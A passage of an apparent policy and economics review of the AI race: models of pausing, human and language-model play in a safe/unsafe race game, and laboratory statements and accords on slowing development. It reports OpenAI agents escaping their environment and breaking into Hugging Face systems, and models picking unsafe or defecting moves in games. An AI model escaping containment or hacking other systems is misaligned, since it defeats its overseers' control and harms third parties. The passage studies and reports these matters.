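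However, users also gain something from slowing down. Under the 0.06 percent rule, they would have 95 percent of the computing power from the first day, though they would use it on weaker models for years longer. Careful timing can also reduce their losses. In Gan's paper on risk ceilings, a laboratory can spend 7.5 months on safety first and then follow its usual path of development, using a smaller share of its much larger computing power. If safety research is as productive as in the baseline, users lose about 4 percent of the value they would otherwise get over five years.

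People outside the laboratories would want more caution, because they have far more to lose. Counting what users lose from delay has the opposite effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose the laboratories' businesses and the prize are worth $10 trillion together. A month of delay costs the laboratories $25 billion, or 0.25 percent of what they would lose in a catastrophe, which is the hurdle under a common rule. If users also lose $1 trillion for every month of delay, the hurdle rises to 10.25 percent. That is above the racing hurdle, so even racing laboratories would be going too slowly.

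But a catastrophe would also harm everyone else. If each of eight billion people loses only one year of life, valued at the $250,000 that Jones uses for Americans, the loss is $2,000 trillion. The hurdle then drops to 0.05 percent, and even the common rule is too fast. The true hurdle could be higher or lower than these figures. If AI greatly lengthens lives, as Bostrom assumes, each month of delay costs much more than $1 trillion. If a catastrophe kills everyone, each person loses many years instead of one.

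### How long a leader can pause

The common rule binds every laboratory in the model, but it might not bind a foreign rival. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country that is six months behind and does not slow down. If the leading country adopts the 0.06 percent rule, the second country overtakes it after about 14 months.

A leader that stops completely can still stay ahead for longer than its lead suggests. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, but that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. The reason is that much of a follower's progress comes from copying, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. If $a$ is the speed of the follower's own research, and copying closes a fraction $\delta$ of the gap $G$ each month, then catching up with a halted leader takes

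$$T^*=\frac{1}{\delta}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

months. A six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time imply that copying supplies about 80 percent of the follower's speed at first. After six months it has closed more than two thirds of the gap, but the rest takes another six. Between laboratories that are only weeks apart there is little to copy, so a pause could last hardly longer than the lead itself.

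If the leader spent the 12 months on safety research, the worldwide chance of catastrophe in the baseline would fall from 80 to 29 percent. This assumes that once one country completes the takeoff period, the other no longer poses a danger, for instance because the winner can defend against it. If the follower also completes its takeoff, the pause lowers the chance only from 99 to 94 percent. Whether the leader can protect the world from a careless follower therefore matters more than the length of the pause.

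The estimate may also be too favorable because computing power builds up while the leader pauses, which speeds up its progress afterward. A laboratory that pauses for the first 12 months finishes only about five months later than it otherwise would. After a 36-month pause, it goes through the whole takeoff period in less than four months. Gan measures the danger of training stronger models by how far capability rises, so the faster pace adds nothing to it. If faster progress is more dangerous because people have less time to notice problems, long pauses are less safe than they appear in the model.

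Slowing down late can be worse than not slowing down at all. A ceiling on monthly hazard makes the leader safer considered alone, but in Gan's example it raises the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent. The leader slows down most at the highest levels of capability, where the danger is greatest, so the less careful follower gets close to it there.

If both countries pause, neither gains on the other. A 24-month pause by both would cut the chance of catastrophe to 7 percent, again assuming that the first to finish ends the danger. But as computing power grows, a country that cheats in secret can advance faster. A follower that cheated at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. After a year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, even though its visible position hasn't changed. The other country must detect the cheating and respond within that time,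 so it needs closer monitoring as the pause goes on.

In Gan's example, both countries are willing to pay for this monitoring until month 19 of the pause. Halving its cost extends that to month 32, and doubling it prevents any agreement from starting. These dates depend on invented values for what each country gains and loses. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but were still six months behind, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up even at the start of the pause, so deterring it would take nearly three times as much monitoring.

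### If every finding were public

Open source could in theory replace both the rule and the monitoring, at least among laboratories in one country. In Gan's ideal version, every laboratory publishes its findings immediately, so all of them work from the same frontier and arrive on the same day.

A laboratory that does less research in this scenario slows everyone down equally, so it doesn't fall behind its rivals. Suppose its restraint delays the shared arrival by a third of a month. Its loss from discounting and the reduction in the industry's hazard are then each a third of what a full month's delay would produce under a common rule, so the laboratory makes the same choice as it would under that rule. Research falls to an average of 0.06 percent of computing power without anyone enforcing a limit.

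Real openness falls short of this. A laboratory that publishes after three months keeps a three-month lead, and one that holds back its best ideas has a reason to race again. The redactions in METR's report suggest that laboratories value this kind of secrecy. The model also leaves out each laboratory's research costs. If everyone can use each discovery immediately, laboratories may spend less on research and chips, and the slow path might not get the computing power it relies on.

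The biggest gap in the case for publishing everything is that foreign rivals can read the findings too. In Gan's two-country model, halving the rate of copying gives the leader almost three more months before a follower catches up, and lowers the worldwide chance of catastrophe by 11 percentage points if the leader uses the time to pause. Publishing everything would end the race at home, but it would also speed up copying, leaving less time to pause before a foreign rival caught up.

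## Laboratory experiments on racing

Race theory describes how calculating players would behave. Experimenters have now observed how people and language models behave in a simplified AI race. People's choices depended much less on the size of the risk than theory predicts, and the language models differed too much from one another for a single description to fit them all.

### The game

Two players each run a company developing a technology. In every round, each chooses safe or unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. A safe move takes a company one step forward, and an unsafe move takes it 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the race lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and if they tie, each gets 50. The game follows Han and colleagues' model of careful and careless developers.

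The players also share 4 points every round in proportion to their speed, and a safe player spends 1 point on precautions. This gives the following payoffs per round.

| Player's own move | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

An unsafe move earns 1.4 points more than a safe one whatever the rival does, and moves the player half a step further. The risk comes only at the end, when the winner may suffer a setback and lose everything, including the prize. The chance of a setback is a fixed maximum multiplied by the winner's share of unsafe moves. If the maximum is 60 percent and the winner played unsafe in a third of the rounds, the chance is 20 percent. Tied players both face this risk, but a player who finishes behind does not and keeps the points from each round.

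The next table gives a player's average total for the whole race.

| | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always unsafe, against always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always safe, against always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At the two higher risk levels, both players would do much better if they both played safe. But a rival can beat a player who always plays safe by making one unsafe move and playing safe from then on, which wins by half a step. In a nine-round race, this strategy carries only a 10 percent risk even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, and it earns about 99 points on average.

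Unsafe moves only affect who wins the race. They don't end it sooner or make the prize bigger, so the game models competition for a lead and can't be used to estimate the value of a shared advance.

### How people played

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through the website Prolific. 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. Each pair played one race, with a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Participants earned £2 for about 20 minutes plus a bonus of £2 per 100 points, so the 100-point prize for winning was worth £2.

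To predict how people would play, the researchers simulated a population in which players tend to copy whoever earns more. The simulated players could always play safe, always play unsafe, or start with either move and then copy the rival's last one. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed this simulation before giving the same game to language models. The table compares the simulation's predictions with what people did from the second round on.

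| Share of unsafe moves | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simulation | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |

The simulated players turn cautious at 90 percent because winning by playing unsafe is then worth so little. Someone who starts safe and then copies an always-unsafe rival finishes half a step behind and keeps about 17 points for certain, while someone who matches that rival from the start keeps only 7 on average. Among real players, Fernández Domingos and Han found no difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups, a comparison they had planned in advance. A simulation with much more randomness matches the data more closely, but they chose its settings for that purpose.

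The researchers added the 10 percent group later. Its higher rate of unsafe play is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not after controlling for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk, and allowing for the influence that paired players have on each other. The groups also played on different dates, and 69 percent of the players in that group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. It is therefore unclear whether the size of the risk affected how people played. Their general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their play.

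The rival's last move was a better predictor. Among players who had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. However, some pairs may play unsafe more than others, which would make the two players' moves correlate even if neither was responding to the other. In the preregistered analysis, which accounts for this, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance.

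The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, a player's odds of making an unsafe move rose by about a third for each step they trailed. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out first-round choices. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimate is reversed, and the odds rose by roughly a fifth for each step they led. Across all situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play unsafe. That could still hide a real effect of falling behind, because people who like unsafe moves also tend to get ahead.

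*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* reports an experiment in which players invested most when they were level, less when they led and least when they trailed, as Vickers's theory of races broadly suggests. The difference between this game and the AI race may come from their payoffs. Investment in a patent race costs money, so a player with little chance of winning saves by giving up. In the AI race, an unsafe move pays more in every round, and a player who stays behind never faces the setback. Real laboratories that trail have to pay for extra speed, as players do in the patent race.

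A person playing for £2 also has no investors, staff or regulators to answer to. The role-playing game Intelligence Rising is somewhat closer to real decisions because players act as company executives and government leaders. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), six years of these games supported the worry that runaway competition leads to reckless use of unsafe technology. But the game's designers also use it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so it isn't a neutral test of how executives would behave.

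### How language models played

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play against copies of themselves, with 60 players per model. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano played unsafe 17 percent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. Three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. People played unsafe 56 percent of the time. For five of the models, the paper also gives the share of unsafe moves at each level of risk.

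| Maximum risk | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 83.8% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, though far less than the simulation predicts. Claude Opus 5 changed the most. It almost always played unsafe at 10 percent risk and almost never at 90 percent, and its overall unsafe rate of 33 percent implies that it mostly played safe at 60 percent too. At each risk level, its usual choice was the one that earns the two players the most combined. This is easier against a copy of itself, which is likely to make the same choice. The result doesn't show how the model would play against a more aggressive rival.

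GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to people's, but the average doesn't show how much people varied. The researchers sorted players by their first five rounds and found eleven common patterns of play. People appeared in all eleven, while all of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. The models' narrower range is not very surprising, because 60 runs of one model are more like one person playing 60 times than like 60 different people, but it matters for anyone who wants to use a language model in place of a group of human players.

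Unsafe play also rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, when the prompt described the company's executive as willing to take risks instead of averse to them. This effect was far larger than that of the stated risk for GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, but for Claude Opus 5 the stated risk mattered at least as much. The rates in the table therefore describe the models under one prompt, and a company could get very different behavior from the same model by changing a sentence in it.

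It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on a different model, the small, open-weight Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent. The seven models may do better, but the paper doesn't report the same test for them.

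### Races with three to five players

The researchers also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe 84 to 87 percent of the time, far more than in two-player races.

That jump is not good evidence that having more rivals makes players more reckless, because the payoffs changed too. The players still share 4 points a round, so if all five play safe, each gets 0.8 points, spends 1 on precautions and ends up losing 0.2. A five-way tie also gives each player only 20 points, which makes getting ahead more valuable than in a two-player race. The larger races had no matching two-player races for comparison.

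GPT-5-nano played unsafe more often when it was behind, 33 percent of the time in last place and 20 percent in the lead. With prompts that encouraged risk, the order reversed, to 50 percent in last place and 63 percent in the lead. Pham and colleagues suggest that this is because players who often choose unsafe moves end up in front. The same problem makes the human results hard to interpret.

### When everyone shares the loss

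In all of these races, a setback ruins only the player who suffers it. The player in second place is therefore safe from the leader's setback, which would not be true in a race toward a catastrophe for everyone. Suppose instead that a single draw, at the winner's level of risk, decided whether both players lost everything. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player who dropped half a step behind an always-unsafe rival would keep 1.7 points on average instead of 17, while keeping pace would still be worth 7. A shared catastrophe can therefore make it worthwhile to match a reckless rival, because holding back no longer protects the player who does it, as in Tan's cancellation effect.

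Older experiments have tested shared losses without a race. Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Probabilistic Destruction of Common Pool Resources*, let people take money from a shared resource, with a chance that the resource would be destroyed for everyone. In games where rational play already carried a significant chance of destruction, players destroyed the resource every time, and usually quickly. Some games also had a safe equilibrium that would have earned the players close to the maximum, but they didn't settle on it. This gives less reason to hope that two countries will both pause if each would prefer a joint pause to a race, because they may not find the better outcome or trust each other to keep to it.

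*Climate Games*, by Andrews, Delton and Kline, describes a game that adds the cost of safety. Six players first decide how much to take from a common fund, and what they take determines the risk of a disaster and the cost of preventing one. They then decide how much of the money to spend on prevention. AI laboratories that earn money from more capable models and then have to pay for safety research are in a similar position, although this game has no prize for being first.

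People seem to respond to a shared risk if it is large enough. In a well-known game about climate change, six players start with 40 units each and can pay up to 4 units into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, everyone may lose what they have kept. In the original experiment, half of the groups reached the target when the chance of loss was 90 percent, and none did when it was 10 percent.

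Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave this game to five language models. Four of the models contributed about 20 units, an equal share, at every risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and there was nothing to protect. When the prompt said that only the player's own earnings mattered, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed 8 units at a 10 percent risk and 20 at a 90 percent risk, but most of the other models still barely responded to the size of the risk. Han is an author of this paper and of the two AI race experiments, so these studies are not fully independent.

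Their restraint was also fragile. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players always reached the target, but when one Qwen3-235B player replaced a Gemini player, only 11 of 30 groups did. The Qwen player usually contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, and the other players had contributed nothing extra to cover the shortfall. An agreement among laboratories that fails if any one of them defects would have the same weakness.

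Experiments can also test whether a smaller disaster would make players more careful, which Tan doubts. *Adversity is a school of wisdom* (2014) used a repeated game in which four players faced random damage. Players cooperated more, and for longer, when cooperation made damage less likely than when it only made the damage smaller. Players who had not been cooperating were also more likely to start after damage occurred. This suggests that a survivable accident could slow a race, but the game had no prize for being first that could tempt players back to their old behavior.

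## What developers and governments have said and signed about speed

In 2026 the heads of several leading laboratories said publicly that AI development should slow down, but none has signed anything that would make the laboratories slow down together. Most of the limits on speed they have accepted are brief ones that a company set only for itself.

Statements like these are weak evidence about motives, and what a developer gives up is better evidence. In the earlier example of two equally capable countries, where a racer always beats a country that pauses, each country benefits if the other pauses, whatever it does itself. A country that intends to race would therefore call for a joint slowdown just as readily as one that would keep to it. Such a call may reflect a real conflict between private and common interest, but it may also be public relations or an attempt to hold a lead by stopping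 everyone where they are.

### Willing to slow down, but not alone

In January, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, both said, without making any commitment, that they would prefer to slow down if their rivals did too. In an essay the same month, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", arguing that authoritarian countries would keep going even if every company in the democracies stopped.

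In February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments, in place since 2023, to stop training stronger models if its safeguards weren't ready. A company that cared only about its image would have had reason to keep them, at least until they began to hurt it. The decision is therefore better evidence than the January remarks were that Anthropic thought it would lose too much by slowing down alone. Similarly, in Gan's simulation, a laboratory that restrains itself alone loses while its rivals gain.

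Anthropic returned to the subject in June and suggested that a slowdown might benefit the world if the company's peers agreed to it and someone could enforce it. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic had filed to go public days earlier, and that critics have long accused it of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous.

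The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July. The signers wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI development, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing it. The letter was not binding and, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it was a request to prepare for later coordination, not to change the pace now. It had 1,134 signers at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the blogger Willison later reported 1,324. The signers included senior leaders such as Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

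The signers wanted a way to slow frontier AI development as a whole. The government could already hold back individual models. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which slowing down alone would put any laboratory at too great a disadvantage. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, though, each player does better by racing even when it knows the others will stop. If the laboratories faced one, what Hassabis and Amodei said in January would be untrue, and only an enforced rule could slow anyone. If the two men meant what they said, good enough assurances about what rivals are doing might be enough. The letter is consistent with both cases because the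 requested tools could be used to enforce a rule or to provide those assurances.

### A call to slow down and an accord on audits

By September two laboratories had gone further. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

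In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) reversed his January position. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of agents like OpenAI's, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He had seen little point in earlier calls for a pause because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom similarly argues that a pause is most useful once researchers have the dangerous system or something close to it.

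The essay has a three-step plan:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this alone.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei said some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

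Only the second and third steps could limit speed, and nobody has adopted them yet. The one step Anthropic took concerned safety practice, although evaluators inside a company could later check whether the company was keeping to a speed limit.

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies should set up:

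1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

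The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and not legally binding, though it leaves open the possibility of later laws. It sets no limit on speed, so a company could pass every audit and still train its next model as fast as its chips allowed. Gan therefore expects the accord to lower the risk without slowing the race.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks took it as proof that the companies were accepting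 responsibility. Basu also writes that Trump increasingly sees American dominance in AI as part of his legacy. That aim gives his administration its own reason to prefer audits to limits on speed.

### Two weeks alone, two or three months together

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would limit how fast frontier companies develop AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines the law's five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how quickly AI can improve itself, and pacing of the frontier. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, companies would have to assess risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, and the government or licensed testers could block training as well as release. The fifth element, pacing, would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels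 of capability unless safety had kept up.

Under the limit on self-improvement, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from competition and investors.

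A 14-day wait does not delay progress by 14 days, because researchers can go on using the previous model. If the new model would make research $s$ times as fast as the old one does, a wait of $W$ days delays later progress by

$$W\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

days.

| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% faster | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8.2 days |
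| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 12.6 days | 54 days | 81 days |

So a developer loses little by waiting while each model is only slightly more useful to researchers than the last. It loses much more if self-improvement takes off, which is when Amodei wants the wait to work. Anthropic can still use the new model for safety and security research during the wait. A law's effect would depend heavily on how it defined "significantly more capable", since a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps.

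The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is about the closest thing in the public record to a measure of how private and common interests differ. Amodei apparently thinks a wait of two or three months is worthwhile if every frontier company has to observe it, but that two weeks is enough to begin with for Anthropic alone, as race theory predicts. However, recommending a strict law doesn't constrain a company until the law passes, so Anthropic might not choose the longer wait if Congress asked it to start immediately.

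Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei described the delay as "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company moved technical staff to security work, found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and stopped releasing new frontier models to the public until it had better tools for detecting misuse. Parekh reports that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

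These steps are stronger evidence than any of the statements, but investors did not treat them as a great sacrifice. At that morning's price of about $99 a share, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.8 trillion. If a six-week delay pushed back all its future profits by six weeks, and investors required a return of 10 percent a year, the company would lose about $21 billion, or just over 1 percent of its value. Instead, the shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading. A share price can move for many reasons in a single morning, but the rise suggests that investors expected the delay to cost little, perhaps because they thought it would affect only one model.

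### Limits on capability

On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Laboratories would agree on a series of limits and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, also describes safeguards before each step up. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants the first check to test how well people can monitor a model, but has not said where the limit should be or how a laboratory would pass.

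The proposal is not yet binding, and it would limit speed only indirectly. A laboratory could continue at full speed if its safeguards were always ready in time, but might have to stop for years if they were weak.

Any such limit needs a measure of capability. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before the training that turns it into an assistant. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10 and a loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity, of about 2.3. Both numbers fall as models improve. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). This is a concession for a company in a close race. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had redacted much of METR's evidence to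 avoid helping other developers.

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but did not commit Anthropic to a limit. Kaplan objects that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that laboratories could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them toward reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve problems. A laboratory could stop just short of the limit and make its model far more capable in that later stage, so limiting one input to capability might redirect the race without slowing it.

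### Who would benefit from a speed limit

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is also suspicious of Amodei but wants more regulation. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but he observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when it called for a slowdown. He also doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

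Parekh notes that the proposed rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would not burden small start-ups. The rules could still protect the leading companies from competition with one another. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing "commercial advantage".

How much protection a leader gets depends on the kind of rule. If every company has to wait 60 days after each major model, everyone loses about the same amount of time and leads stay as they are. A limit on capability can shrink a lead. If laboratory A reaches the limit in March and laboratory B reaches it in May, but neither has adequate safeguards until June, both resume development at the same time and A loses its two-month lead.

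One could therefore read the November proposals as each company asking for the rule that suits it. Anthropic, whose revenue was growing faster, emphasized a waiting period, while OpenAI, whose revenue had stopped growing, wanted limits on capability. This reading doesn't fit perfectly, because Amodei's plan also includes capability thresholds, and a company concerned only with its lead would not have delayed its own training.

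Altman, Hassabis, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported Amodei's September essay within hours, according to Parekh, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented. These reactions don't settle the matter. Nvidia sells chips to the competing AI laboratories, so a joint slowdown would reduce its sales without protecting it from any rival. Endorsements can also mean little. Musk signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in AI development and founded xAI the same year.

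### Whether laboratories may agree to slow down

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less. Felstead (2026) warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that the law might rule out a joint pause. Public safety is not a reliable defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defense from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap work could endanger the public.

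On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for slowing down by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

Whatever a court decides, the subscribers have identified a real cost to users, who get better models later when laboratories stop racing. The laboratories save what they would have spent on taking customers from each other, but the user surveys suggest that a joint delay of one month could cost American users several billion dollars over a year. A planner would weigh this cost against any reduction in the risk of catastrophe, but the ordinary antitrust test of harm to competition has no obvious way to count that reduction.

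Laboratories have some lawful ways around the problem. Competitors can generally lobby together for a law that binds them all. Each can also decide by itself to slow down after seeing a rival do so. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model stop this way, although each is more inclined to wait for the other if it learns of a rival's stop late. Kaplan says laboratories could adopt Pachocki's limits individually, which may be easier to defend than a signed agreement.

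### Warning while racing

In November, the Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

Amodei's defense is that a careful company at the frontier can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices. For example, he asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices won them over, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company can set a good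 example from second place, and that Anthropic's racing makes others race too.

Both effects are plausible, and nobody has measured which is larger. But a laboratory can't excuse its speed by claiming that slowing down on its own would achieve nothing. In Gan's simulation of three laboratories, a catastrophe becomes noticeably less likely when one of them nearly stops its capability research. A laboratory may still refuse to do this because of what it would lose to its rivals.

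### Slowing down and China

Amodei's objection in January, that authoritarian countries would keep going, also applies to his own waiting period. He puts the American lead over China at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. One wait would use up little of that, but waits add up. Suppose American laboratories each train four major new models a year and wait 60 to 90 days after each. They lose about a month a year if each model makes research 10 percent faster than the one before, and four to six months if each doubles the speed of research, which could be the whole lead.

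Amodei proposes slowing China down as well, with tighter export controls on chips, while seeking an agreement on safety. He still calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The White House has also made a small start on cooperation by taking steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Like the Accord, a hotline may help governments respond to an accident, but it leaves each country free to develop AI as fast as it can.
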